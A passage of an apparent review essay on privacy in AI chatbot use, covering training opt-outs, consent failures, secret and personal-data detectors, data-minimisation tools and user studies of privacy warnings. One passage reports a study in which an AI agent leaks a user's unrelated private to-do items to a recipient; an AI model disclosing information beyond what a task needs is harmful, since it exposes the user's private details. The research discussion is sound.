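Business customers mostly get the opposite default. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. Businesses can pay lawyers to read the terms, and they evidently prefer that their data not be used for training. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a default is what most people would choose, so this preference counts against training by default. But businesses also have trade secrets and customers to protect, so their preference is only a rough guide to what individuals would want.

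### How many people change the settings

Few users seem to know what they are giving away, though the evidence is thin. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Of those who answered questions about the training opt-out, 14% had used it. Each person saw only four of nine privacy controls, so that is about twenty people out of roughly 160. In the study by Nezhad and colleagues, none of the ten participants looked for ChatGPT's privacy settings until an on-screen panel pointed them out, and then five used them.

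Many people do not know that they can opt out of having their chats used for training. Of the 18 ChatGPT users whom Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed in 2023, 14 had not heard of the option. At the time, opting out in ChatGPT's settings also turned off the chat history. A user who wanted to opt out but keep her history had to submit a form linked deep in a help article, and no participant found the form unaided. ChatGPT now has a separate switch for training, so this result is partly out of date. The switch's label, "Improve the model for everyone", still makes opting out sound a little selfish, and King and colleagues describe it as an attempt to make users feel guilty.

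Misunderstandings about the technology may matter more than where a switch is placed. Eight of the 19 interviewees pictured the chatbot as a search engine that looks up keywords and combines what it finds. Eight thought the company used their messages only to judge whether an answer had been good. One of them couldn't see how her postcode could turn up in a reply to somebody else. Only three people brought up memorisation before the interviewers did. When the interviewers explained it to the other 16, four became more worried, but most of the others did not, often because they felt they had shared nothing sensitive.

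That last answer is reasonable if it is true, but the woman with the broken script would probably have given it too.

### More control, more disclosure

Companies usually respond to privacy worries by offering more settings. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2012) reports a set of experiments suggesting that this can backfire. People who feel in control of releasing their information may reveal more of it and end up more exposed, an effect the paper calls the control paradox.

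In one experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions about their lives for a new campus networking site. The researchers told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a randomly chosen half. Students in the second group faced half the risk of exposure, yet they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers think random selection made students feel they had lost control over publication, and that this bothered them more than the lower risk reassured them.

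The students in the lottery wrote no less than the other students in reply to the open-ended questions about their courses, which suggests that they weren't simply unwilling to put effort into a profile that might never appear.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 200 students. Some expected only other students to see their profiles, and others expected faculty to see them too. Students in the lottery were clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions if faculty could read the answers. Among students who were certain to appear, having faculty in the audience made much less difference. Being able to decide what to release seems to have distracted them from who would read it.

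The last experiment gave people more control instead of less. In it, 134 people took a survey of ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. For some, answering a question meant agreeing to have the answer published, so they could keep something private only by skipping the question. Others could tick a box to allow publication. Everyone who got a single box for the whole survey ticked it. One group also had boxes for their gender, age and country of birth, and they all ticked those too, although these details make people much easier to identify. People published the most when every question had its own box.

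These studies gave students short surveys, years before ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that there is no objective standard for whether anyone revealed too much. Their evidence of a mistake is that the students responded to things that should not matter, such as a tick box, and ignored things that should, such as whether a reader could identify them.

The settings of an AI assistant could have the same effect. A user who has opted out of training might paste a more sensitive document than she otherwise would, even though the company still stores it and its staff may still open it for other reasons. Kwesi and colleagues found something similar when they asked people how each control would affect their willingness to confide in a chatbot. The option to delete conversations or a whole account raised willingness most, ahead of a training opt-out and of processing on the user's own device,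 which keeps the conversation from reaching the company. People had trouble understanding how the opt-out and on-device processing worked.

It is sensible to say more to a chatbot that offers deletion if deletion works, so this is not necessarily a paradox. But the participants often doubted that it would work. One person interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) said they would be much more confident if there were an independent check on whether companies really delete chats.

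### When consent failed in 2025

Events in 2025 gave users some reason for doubt. In two of them, people pressed a button to share a conversation without understanding how widely they were sharing it.

ChatGPT lets users create a link to a conversation, and for a time the sharing window included a box that, if ticked, let search engines find it. In the summer of 2025, people found shared chats in Google's results, some of them about very private matters. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash, according to King and colleagues, who also found that Amazon was posting shared Nova chats, without users' names, where search engines could index them. Users who ticked OpenAI's box had formally consented. But people mostly use a link to show something to a friend, and it is easy to tick a small box in the same window without thinking about strangers reading the chat.

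Meta's AI app had a public feed of conversations that users had chosen to post. In June 2025, journalists found posts there about medical and legal problems, some under users' real names. Many of these users seemed not to realise that anyone could read their posts. Meta added a warning, shown before posting, that the conversation would be public.

OpenAI's response was more thorough than Meta's because it removed the checkbox. It was also hardly paternalistic, since anyone who wants strangers to read a conversation can still post it on a website. Meta's warning leaves people free to publish whatever they like, and it helps only if they read it.

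The order to keep deleted chats in the New York Times case is different because neither the users nor OpenAI wanted the result. OpenAI's terms allowed for legal exceptions, but a user would have needed unusual foresight to predict from that clause that a newspaper's copyright suit would preserve a conversation about their marriage. OpenAI objected to the order and resumed its usual deletions once it ended.

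An independent audit would not have helped here, since it would only have confirmed that OpenAI was obeying the court. People value deletion more than any other control, according to Kwesi and colleagues, but this case shows that a company can't fully guarantee it. Users can consent only to what the company intends to do and to some risk that a court will overrule it.

### The case for consent

Many users have weighed the privacy risk against the benefit and accept it, so their disclosures are not necessarily mistakes. Eight of the 19 people whom Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed said that getting something done mattered more to them than the privacy risk. One woman pointed out that ChatGPT could not improve her résumé without reading it. A man who used ChatGPT every day for work called the exchange "a fair game".

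People also take precautions. Fifteen of the 19 had at some point removed details, made them up or asked only general questions. One man took the personal information out of emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, then put it back. Another gave up on asking for financial advice because he didn't feel comfortable describing his income and children. They can decide what to share, at least when they can see what they are sharing.

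Surveys in which people say they worry about privacy don't show that those who share a lot are acting against their own interests, just as people who worry about flying may still have good reason to get on planes. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a clash between what chatbot users say they want and what they disclose, a pattern that researchers elsewhere call the privacy paradox. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) argues from an online field experiment that people's behaviour only looks contradictory and that it results from their uncertainty about how large the risk is.

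If Cofone is right, a specific warning about the risk could be more useful than a rule that overrides users' choices. But his argument also weakens the case for relying on consent, because when people cannot estimate a risk, their decision to accept it is weak evidence that it is worth taking.

People's own valuations of their privacy are no more reliable. In the experiments reported in *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010), the value people put on privacy changed markedly with the order in which they considered their options. People also valued privacy more if they already had it, which is known as an endowment effect. If the same is true of chats, users who start with training switched off will want to keep it off, while those who start with it on won't pay much attention. A company could then cite its users' behavior as proof that it had chosen the right default,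 whichever one it chose.

The interviews show how much acceptance can depend on what people know. Six of the eight people who accepted the trade had not heard that they could opt out of training. One of them, the man who called it a fair game, was also the only participant who failed to find the switch in the settings, though he might well have left it on anyway. Another learned about the opt-out during the interview and did not want to use it, because she would have lost her chat history. But she was annoyed at having to choose, and OpenAI has since separated the opt-out from chat history, so the choice was evidently unnecessary.

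King and colleagues want lawmakers to require companies to ask before they train on anyone's chats. That would avoid Solove's dilemma about overriding people's consent, because users would still decide and only the default, which now favors the company, would change. A milder version is Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion to make everyone choose, with neither answer preselected. A company that is confident its users are happy to contribute would lose little data by asking them.

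## Can software tell a needless disclosure from a necessary one?

Asking for consent doesn't protect a user who doesn't know she has pasted a key. To protect her, a tool has to find the key and judge whether her request depends on it. Software is now fairly good at finding details that have a recognisable form, such as keys and email addresses. It is much worse at judging which details a request doesn't need, and a tool that misjudges this may spoil the answer.

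### Finding keys by pattern and randomness

Many companies issue keys in a fixed format, often with a standard prefix and length. A detector can search for that format with a regular expression, a description of a pattern of characters. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in live web applications, notes that searching for such patterns raises fewer false alarms than searching for random-looking text. But it misses any key whose format nobody has written a rule for, and a small clinic's booking system may well use such a key.

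For those keys, detectors measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of its i-th distinct character. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 bits per character, "password" scores 2.75, and a string of 32 different characters scores 5. Computers usually generate keys at random, so keys tend to score high, but so do many harmless strings in web code, such as encoded images and automatically generated file names. Detectors therefore also check the surrounding text, because a random-looking string is much more likely to be a credential if it follows a label such as "apiKey" or "clientSecret".

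False alarms still happen. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested secret scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. One scanner raised ten alarms, all of them false. Six came from a documentation template with the words "username" and "password" where a real login would go. Another was a list of the characters that a web address may contain, which looks extremely random because no character appears twice. Four projects are too few to give a general error rate, but earlier research reviewed in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) also traced most false alarms to overly general patterns and crude tests for randomness.

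*Argus* (2025) describes a more careful method for code repositories. It discards strings that are readable or contain typical placeholder text, then has a language model examine the code around the string, and finally checks how the rest of the project uses the string. A tool that guards a chat window can copy all but the last step, which is usually impossible because the user has pasted only one file.

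### How Privacy Filter labels a message

Names and addresses have no fixed format and aren't random, so finding them takes a model that has learned how people write. OpenAI released one such model, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026. It is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a tool can check a message before anything leaves the user's device. OpenAI also runs Privacy Filter on chats before contractors read them, and uses a modified version internally.

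Privacy Filter is a token classifier. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and labels each one. It labels the whole message in a single pass, using the words on both sides of each token, whereas a chatbot produces its reply one token at a time. OpenAI's model card (2026) lists eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the start, middle or end of a detail, or as a complete detail. With one more label for ordinary text, there are 33 in total.

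Choosing the most likely label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Ben" a 50% chance of being a complete name and a 45% chance of being the start of a longer one. It gives "Morgan" an 80% chance of being the end of a name and a 10% chance of being a complete one. The most likely labels would be "complete name" followed by "end of a name", which is impossible because the longer name has no start. Viterbi decoding instead picks the highest-scoring valid sequence. "Start, end" scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, while "complete, complete" scores 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the filter masks "Ben Morgan" as one name.

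The real decoder also scores each move from one label to the next, and developers can adjust these scores. If they make it easier to start and continue a masked passage, the filter catches more sensitive text but also masks more harmless text. This raises recall, the share of sensitive material that the filter flags, but lowers precision, the share of flagged material that is sensitive.

### How often it is right

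OpenAI's own tests gave very different results for different kinds of text. The scores below count tokens and are for the filter as released.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k: artificial text in several languages, full of personal details | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| CredData: computer code with real and fake credentials | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| SPY: artificial medical and legal questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |

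When OpenAI released the filter, it reported 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on PII-Masking-300k. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset, and precision rose to 96.79% after OpenAI corrected them. On code, the filter found nearly all the credentials, but about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't a credential.

Precision on medical and legal questions is low partly because only the asker's own details are labelled personal in SPY. A filter that masked Daniel's name in his sister's message would be scored as making an error. When OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, precision and recall both rose to about 96%. The filter had to learn which details are labelled personal in SPY as well as how to spot them. Users also differ about what counts as personal, and there is no labelled dataset of one particular user's opinions to train a filter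 on.

The filter has done worse in outside testing. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 datasets and counted a detail as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters. On most of the datasets of personal information, precision was between 31% and 54% and recall between 70% and 85%. On a combined score where 1 is perfect, the filter averaged 0.78 for email addresses but only 0.40 for people's names, which vary more between cultures. It still beat Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, on every dataset of personal information where Uppala compared them. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o beat it on medical questions, by 0.70 to 0.46, but GPT-4o runs on a company's servers, so using it as the filter would mean disclosing the message to that company.

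The filter also depends on clues in the text. In another of OpenAI's tests, it caught 71% of secrets that followed a phrase explaining what they were, but only 36% of secrets that stood alone. OpenAI warns that it may miss unusual names, initials, new key formats and keys split up by other code. It may also mask sample keys, placeholders and other harmless strings that look random. For medical and legal work, OpenAI recommends keeping a human reviewer.

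In the message about the broken script, the filter would probably mask Daniel's name, and the key too if the script labels it clearly. It has no category for diagnoses or medicines, so it would leave the sertraline, the dose and the bipolar disorder unmasked. That happens to be close to what the woman needs, but the filter would also leave them unmasked if she had asked only about the script and mentioned her prescription in passing.

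OpenAI's announcement includes an example of the opposite mistake. In an email about a product launch, the filter masks the names and phone number, but also the launch date, 18 September 2026. If someone asked an assistant to turn the masked email into a schedule, the schedule would be missing the launch date.

A broader detector would flag more than eight kinds of detail. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes research in which an AI system went through nearly 250,000 real queries and marked more than 150,000 phrases that revealed something private, such as a user's plans or work. The researchers used these phrases to train small models that could warn people before they press send. The work is preliminary, and a phrase that reveals a user's plans may be what the assistant needs to help with them.

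### A detail can be essential in one request and useless in another

Improving how software detects personal data is separate from improving how it judges whether a task needs that data. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested a system that removes unnecessary personal data when an AI agent sends information to other software. In 60 test scenarios, pattern matching found 290 sensitive items. Adding a model that recognises names and similar details raised the total to 460, and adding a classifier that looked at meaning found only four more. The system made 44 more removals when it considered what each task meant as well as which fields the other software required.

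Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* that how much a detail matters depends on what the user wants. They removed sensitive statements one at a time from 384 prompts, each containing five, and a separate model scored the answers before and after. The scores have no natural unit and are useful only for comparisons. Removing health information lowered the score by 5.78 points when users wanted a personal conversation, but raised it by 0.19 when they wanted the assistant to carry out a defined task. For defined tasks, then, the health details were at most a slight distraction.

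The choice between deleting a detail and substituting a fake one also depends on the request. When users wanted a defined task done, replacing health information with an invented substitute scored 14.04 points lower than deleting it, because the assistant built its answer on a false fact. A dummy string can safely replace the clinic key, since repairing the script doesn't depend on the key's value. But if a tool changed 50 mg to 100 mg, the woman would get a fluent answer about the wrong dose. In personal conversations, substitution worked slightly better than deletion, since the assistant could still respond with some sympathy.

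Details also overlap. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions both being a student and studying. Deleting only the mention of studying hides very little, so a tool that considers each detail separately may damage a message without making it much more private.

### Searching for the least a model needs

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, turned data minimisation into a problem that a computer can solve:

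maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

The goal is to hide as much as possible while keeping the answer good enough. The user's message is x, and a specifies whether to keep each sensitive detail in it, replace it with something more general, or redact it. The edited message is τ(x; a). The model F answers it, and R puts the original details back into the answer, so that "[NAME1]" becomes "Daniel". Priv measures how private the edited message is, Util measures how good the restored answer is, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality.

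Under this formula, no gain in privacy can justify an answer below the minimum quality. An edit that meets the condition is therefore hard to call troublingly paternalistic. In Dworkin's terms, it changes the user's means but not her ends, as long as γ reflects her idea of a good answer and not the toolmaker's.

Each detail can be kept, made more general or redacted, so a message with five details has 3⁵ = 243 possible versions. To shorten the search, Zhou and colleagues first test each detail by itself. If both redacting it and making it more general spoil the answer, they keep it as it is. They then try the remaining versions from most to least private and stop at the first one whose answer passes. For everyday requests, GPT-4o judges whether the answer is as good as the answer to the original message.

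The search also needs a way to tell which of two versions is more private, so the researchers trained a small model to predict people's choices. It agreed with human raters on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed. The raters didn't reach that level of agreement on more than half the pairs. Because people often disagree about which version is more private, the "most private" version is partly a convention.

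The researchers ran the search for nine models on 315 real messages to chatbots, and on medical and legal exam questions. These are the results for the real messages with the most and least capable models:

| Model that answers | Redacted | Made more general | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 could do without nearly all the sensitive details, while the small model needed most of them. This helps privacy, because people send their messages to companies' servers mainly to use the most capable models, while a very small model can run on their own device. On the exam questions, GPT-4.1 could do without 98% of the details. The paper acknowledges that models may have seen test questions in training, which could make this figure too high.

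The 85.7% figure also applies only to the messages tested. Each had at least three kinds of personal detail, and the researchers excluded messages that were mostly code. They counted details such as names, places and occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that a patient could leave out 86% of her symptoms and still get good medical advice.

The search can measure oversharing but can't prevent it, because it starts by sending the full message to the model to get an answer for comparison. A practical tool has to predict which details the model doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues asked the same nine models to make this prediction directly, and the models did badly. Compared with the search results for GPT-5, their choices mostly exposed more than necessary.

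The models tended to generalize details they could have redacted, even when told that redaction protects more. When two other models tried to guess the original details from the edited messages, they recovered between 5.6% and 14.9% of the generalized details, depending on the dataset, and between 2.7% and 7.7% of the redacted ones.

Oversharing of this kind doesn't harm the answer, so a user who dislikes interference may prefer it to hiding too much. Some predictions did hide more than the search result did. Some of these spoiled the answer, but a fair number still produced a good one, which means the search doesn't always find the least a user needs to disclose.

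### Rewriting the message for the user

IBM researchers built a tool that predicts which disclosures are needless and then lets the user correct the prediction. In *Protecting Users From Themselves*, Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) start from contextual integrity, but working out the norms for every setting is difficult, so they use one rule for all conversations with an assistant: users should share only what is essential to get the answer. They say a message has "contextual privacy" if it contains no sensitive detail that the request doesn't need.

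The tool runs a fairly small language model on the user's own computer. The model identifies the subject and the task, sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and rewrites the message without the non-essential ones. The tool is advisory, so the user can accept the new version, edit it or go back to the original.

In the paper's main example, a user writes that she is Jane, a single parent of two who has just been diagnosed with diabetes, and asks for affordable treatment options. The tool drops her name, her family and the word "affordable", and the rewritten message asks for advice on managing a health condition and finding treatment options for diabetes. This message is more private, but it no longer asks about cost, which was the most important detail if Jane can't pay for the treatments in the reply.

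Another user asked for a funny, rhyming Valentine's poem for his wife, Gili. The tool's rewrite kept her name but left out the rhymes, the holiday and their marriage. Automatic scoring gave the rewrite full marks for privacy but only half marks for usefulness. Her name surely belongs in the poem, and leaving out the rhymes protected almost nothing.

These examples suggest that the test with human participants was a little generous to the tool. People compared 20 messages with their rewritten versions, and 76.2% preferred the rewrites. All of them said the tool had removed the non-essential details, and 85.7% thought it had kept the essential ones. The paper reports 24 participants, but its percentages fit 21 answers, so about 16 people preferred the rewrites. The messages came from a public collection of chats, so the participants didn't need the answers themselves and might have been slower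 than someone like Jane to notice a missing word.

There is better evidence that considering the task helps. Ngong and colleagues compared their IBM tool with Presidio, which looks for personal details regardless of what the user wants. On 20 messages, a judging model scored both at about 0.7 for privacy, but for usefulness it gave the IBM tool a perfect 1.0 and Presidio 0.89. The sample is small, but the direction of the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found.

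The tool doesn't suit requests where the exact text matters, such as translating a legal document. This is a serious gap because people often paste personal information into translation requests. Ngong and colleagues suggest using placeholders instead. That would work for a name in a contract, which the software can put back afterwards, but not for a sensitive paragraph that the user wants translated.

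### A filter that doesn't know the task

An experiment with AI agents, which act for a user in apps such as calendars and messengers, shows the harm of removing too much. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave agents everyday jobs in an artificial workspace that also held information the agents shouldn't pass on. In one job, the user asked the agent to send Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 sent her all twelve, including items about a vet and a plumber that she had no reason to see.

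The researchers then added a filter, a separate model that edited each message before the agent sent it. The filter had no information about the task. Averaged over three agents, the share of scenarios with a leak fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share in which the agent passed on everything it should have also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter removed an average of 1.3 to 2.0 items from each message, including some the recipient needed.

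This measure of usefulness is strict, because a message fails if even one required item is missing. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult, and they tested what agents send to other people, not what users type to an assistant, so the percentages don't predict what a filter would do to ordinary chats. But the cause of the problem also applies to ordinary chats, because a filter given only a list of errands can't identify which of them Nora asked about.

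Improving the agent's own instructions worked far better. One version told the agent to begin by naming the recipient and stating what would be appropriate for that person to know. This and two similar instructions reduced leaks to between 12.5% and 15.4% of scenarios and raised usefulness by 16 to 23 percentage points.

The agent could follow such instructions because it already had all the user's information. A tool meant to keep details from the company's model can't rely on that model to choose which ones to withhold. Like IBM's tool, it needs its own model on the user's device that can read the whole request. A tool that read less would have the same limitation as Goel and Gurevych's filter.

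### When harmful disclosures are rare

If harmful disclosures are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 1,000 messages contain a harmful disclosure, and that a detector catches 98% of these but also flags 4% of the other messages. For every 1,000 messages, it would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 40.

- Right alarms: 0.98 × 5 = 4.9
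- Wrong alarms: 0.04 × 995 = 39.8

The detector raises about 45 alarms, and about 40 of them are false. Its precision is only 11%, although it catches nearly every harmful message and leaves 96% of the harmless ones alone. Privacy Filter reached 94% precision on text full of personal details, but its precision would be lower on messages that rarely contain any.

Wrong alarms here include flags on harmless details that the detector identified correctly. A detector that recognised names perfectly could still raise 40 wrong alarms if 40 people had good reason to include a name.

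Let B be the average harm that a correct block prevents, and C the average harm that a wrong one causes. Blocking does more good than harm only if 4.9 × B is greater than 39.8 × C, so B must be more than about eight times C. If a wrong block wastes two minutes of a user's time, a correct one must be worth more than sixteen minutes to her on average. That average has to include correctly blocked disclosures that nobody would have exploited.

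The general rule is that blocking pays if

B / C > f(1 − p) / (r × p)

where p is the share of messages with a harmful disclosure, r is the detector's recall and f is the share of harmless messages it flags. With recall fixed at 98%, the break-even point changes a lot with the other two numbers:

| Harmful messages per 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Harm prevented must exceed |
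|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 4.9 | 39.8 | 8.1 × cost of a wrong block |
| 1 | 4% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 41 × |
| 50 | 4% | 49.0 | 38.0 | 0.8 × |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 × |

Catching every harmful message instead of 98% of them would lower the break-even point in the first row only from 8.1 to 8.0. Reducing false alarms helps much more, which favours details with a distinctive format. A detector for one company's key format might reach the last row, but nothing in Uppala's results suggests that a detector of names could.

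Software that searches chats for secrets can mistake placeholders for real ones. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used pattern matching to search 82,843 ChatGPT conversations containing code for API keys and other secrets. It flagged 1,380 conversations, many because ChatGPT had written a placeholder for the user to fill in. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders. It was right 99.7% of the time on artificial examples, half of them real-looking keys. It classified 209 of the flagged conversations as containing real secrets, but a manual check found real secrets in only 111 of those.

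The user supplied the secret in 84 of the 111 cases, or about one in every thousand conversations with code. The search patterns relied on labels such as "SECRET", so they may have missed unlabelled keys, and the true rate could be higher. The measured rate puts keys in the second row of the table unless the detector has a very low false-alarm rate.

How much harm a wrong alarm does also depends on what the tool does next. A wrong block without an override may leave the user without an answer, while a wrong warning delays her by a few seconds, though she may stop reading warnings if she gets too many. At work, a wrong alarm can hold up an employee who was only trying to finish a task. If a tool redacts a chat after the user has her answer but before a reviewer reads it, a wrong redaction does her almost no harm. A developer could therefore set Privacy Filter to favour recall for stored chats,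 and precision when it might stop someone from sending a message.

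## Do warnings and suggested edits change what people send?

A tool that flags needless details in a message protects users only if they act on its advice. In the studies so far, people removed more when a tool marked a particular detail and offered a quick replacement. Simply inviting them to review their own text had very little effect. Most of the evidence comes from short, supervised sessions, and the few longer trials had mixed results.

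### Ten students and a panel

Nezhad and colleagues tested their panel on ten computer science students at an American university. In two sessions, the students used a replica of ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as summarising emails, classifying customer complaints and looking up the maintenance rules in a housing contract. The researchers had planted names, social security numbers and other private details in the documents, and told the students only afterwards that the study was about privacy. The students had no panel in the first session. In the second, one to four days later, the panel held back any message containing private details it detected.

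Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and they sent most of the sensitive details in their documents. Another left the sender and recipient lines out of some emails but stopped in later tasks. The tenth barely used the chatbot.

Of the ten students who had the panel, nine used the chatbot seriously. Three of them replaced everything the panel flagged, five replaced some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The tenth only asked the chatbot to classify two emails and ignored the flags. Four students also began cutting details by hand before pressing send, but only after the panel had stopped them at least once.

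In a companion paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) report that all ten students had completed a survey at least a week before the first session, and all had written that users could protect sensitive information by leaving it out. Once they had a contract to search, they forgot about this or didn't bother. Mill made an exception for people too absorbed to think properly, and a student in the middle of a task seems to be a mild case.

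The panel also prompted users to judge whether the task needed the detail, which software does badly. A student searching a car lease saw that the panel had flagged dates of birth, went back to the task description, and concluded that the task didn't need them. Another kept the names in a set of emails because the summaries would be useless without them.

The comparison has weaknesses. The students always used the panel in the second session, after they had already done similar tasks without it. The private details belonged to invented people, and a researcher was recording, though with his microphone and camera off. The detector also recognised every planted item in its six categories, which no real detector would do. Still, nobody replaced any details with placeholders or fakes in the first session and eight people did in the second, which practice alone is unlikely to explain.

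The documents also contained private details outside the panel's categories, such as bank account numbers and insurance IDs. A note at the bottom of the panel warned that its list might be incomplete, but only one student looked for other details. Four others, two of whom praised the note, noticed some of these details or remarked that there might be more, but did nothing.

The students hadn't protected such details without the panel either, so this doesn't show that the panel made anyone careless. But the panel would miss the key belonging to the woman with the broken script, and she could easily think she had dealt with the problem once she replaced Daniel's name.

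### Marking the details, or only inviting edits

A larger experiment compared two ways of letting people edit their disclosures. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI when they applied for jobs. Afterwards, one group submitted the transcript unedited, a second could edit it freely, and a third could edit it after a language model had underlined the personal details and offered to replace each one with a placeholder or something vaguer.

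| | No editing | Free editing | AI-suggested edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Personal details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in personal details through editing | None | Up 2.6% | Down 41.2% |
| Edits that reduced personal details | None | 19.23% | 95.48% |
| "Improved my sense of privacy control", out of 5 | Not asked | 3.92 | 4.08 |

People who could edit freely mostly used the chance to improve their answers. They corrected typos and added things they had forgotten to say, and some of the additions revealed more about them.

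The contrast between 95.48% and 19.23% is less precise than it looks. The paper classifies only 24 edits from the free-editing group, so 19.23% is probably about five edits. It also reports that 22.6% of that group, or 14 people, ended up with fewer personal details, which is hard to reconcile with five edits. The number of details left per message is a better measure, but the groups may have started at different levels. If the third group cut its details by 41.2% and finished with 0.107 per message, it must have started with about 0.18, already fewer than the other groups. The edits would then explain only about half of the final gap.

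When shown the suggestions, the users who had revealed the most personal details removed the smallest share of them. The quarter of users who had revealed the least started with an average of 3.5 details and removed 62% of them. The quarter who had revealed the most started with an average of 13.3 and removed 36%, which left them with eight or nine.

The editing came after the interview, so it changed only what the researchers received. OpenAI's models had already conducted the conversation and searched it for personal details. For an ordinary user, the closest equivalent would be editing a stored chat.

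The participants also had little reason to keep a detail, because they had finished the interview and weren't waiting for an answer that depended on the name of their school. Li and colleagues found that the edited transcripts were about as relevant, clear and specific as the others, but that measures their value to an interviewer. A user who removes her dose from a question about her dose gets a less useful answer.

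### Feeling protected

The two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy (3.92 and 4.08, a difference that could easily be chance) and were equally confident about what they had shared. Yet the free-editing group had, on balance, removed nothing. This resembles the control paradox that Brandimarte and colleagues described.

One of the students with the panel did something similar. He used it to opt out of training and switch off the chatbot's memory, then stopped replacing personal details. He reasoned that the company had promised not to train on his chats and would lose a lot of money if it broke the promise. A button labelled "Anonymize all" led three other students to think at first that the panel had already replaced the details it listed. Anyone who kept believing this would have sent those details unchanged.

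People also find it hard to tell a good detector from a mediocre one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked twelve ChatGPT users to try two versions of *Rescriber*, a browser extension. One version used GPT-4o, which found 88% of the personal details in a separate test. The other used a model small enough to run on a laptop, which found 63%. People removed an average of 8.0 details per message with the first version and 4.1 with the second. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, even on how much each version reduced what they disclosed.

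Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference in opinion. But the result makes sense, because users can see what a tool has highlighted but have to search for what it missed. When one man caught an omission, he said the tool lost "all of its reputability with me right away". So satisfaction scores may mainly show that users haven't yet noticed a mistake.

The Rescriber sessions produced better evidence on another question, whether people know how much a detail matters to the answer. Of 58 attempts to get a useful reply from an edited message, 84% succeeded. One woman expected worse advice after removing some health information from her prompt, but found the new reply very similar to the old one. If people overestimate how much leaving things out worsens the answer, as she did, showing them the two answers side by side might persuade them better than a warning. This comparison requires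 sending the full message, so it could only be a demonstration with harmless text.

Zhou and colleagues tested Rescriber only with people who already worried about privacy, and 11 of the 12 had previously tried to limit what they told ChatGPT. Participants worked on a researcher's computer while the researcher watched. Many declined to use the prompts they most wanted to protect, such as questions about family legal matters, because someone was recording the session. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have spoken too favorably of the tool because they were being observed. There was also no session without the tool, so the study can't show how much participants would have removed by themselves.

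### Why people overrule a flag

Reddit users have practice deciding what to reveal, because many posts make no sense without personal details. Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 of them for *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*. Each brought a published post that had worried them and a second post they had made from a throwaway account or had hesitated to write. A detection model flagged passages in both posts, and the interviewers went through the flags one by one.

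The model raised 851 flags. People agreed that 58% of the flags marked a risky disclosure, but they chose to change only 15% of the flagged passages. Even when they agreed with a flag, they left the text unchanged 72% of the time.

The users' own ratings suggest this was not a failure, though it would look like one from the number of edits alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, the passages users agreed were risky and then changed scored an average of 3.6 for risk and 2.6 for importance to the post. Those they agreed were risky but left alone averaged 2.2 for risk and 3.7 for importance. So people tended to change the passages they considered riskier and less important, as one would hope if they were making an informed choice. However, they gave the ratings in the same conversation as the decisions, and some may have adjusted one to suit the other.

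People often had good reasons for rejecting flags. In 40.8% of rejections, the person didn't mind sharing the detail. Another 30.8% of rejected flags made no sense, such as a flag on the word "the". In 7.5%, the model missed the context, as when it flagged a mention of Tacoma in a forum about Tacoma. It also flagged false ages and genders that some people had given to protect themselves.

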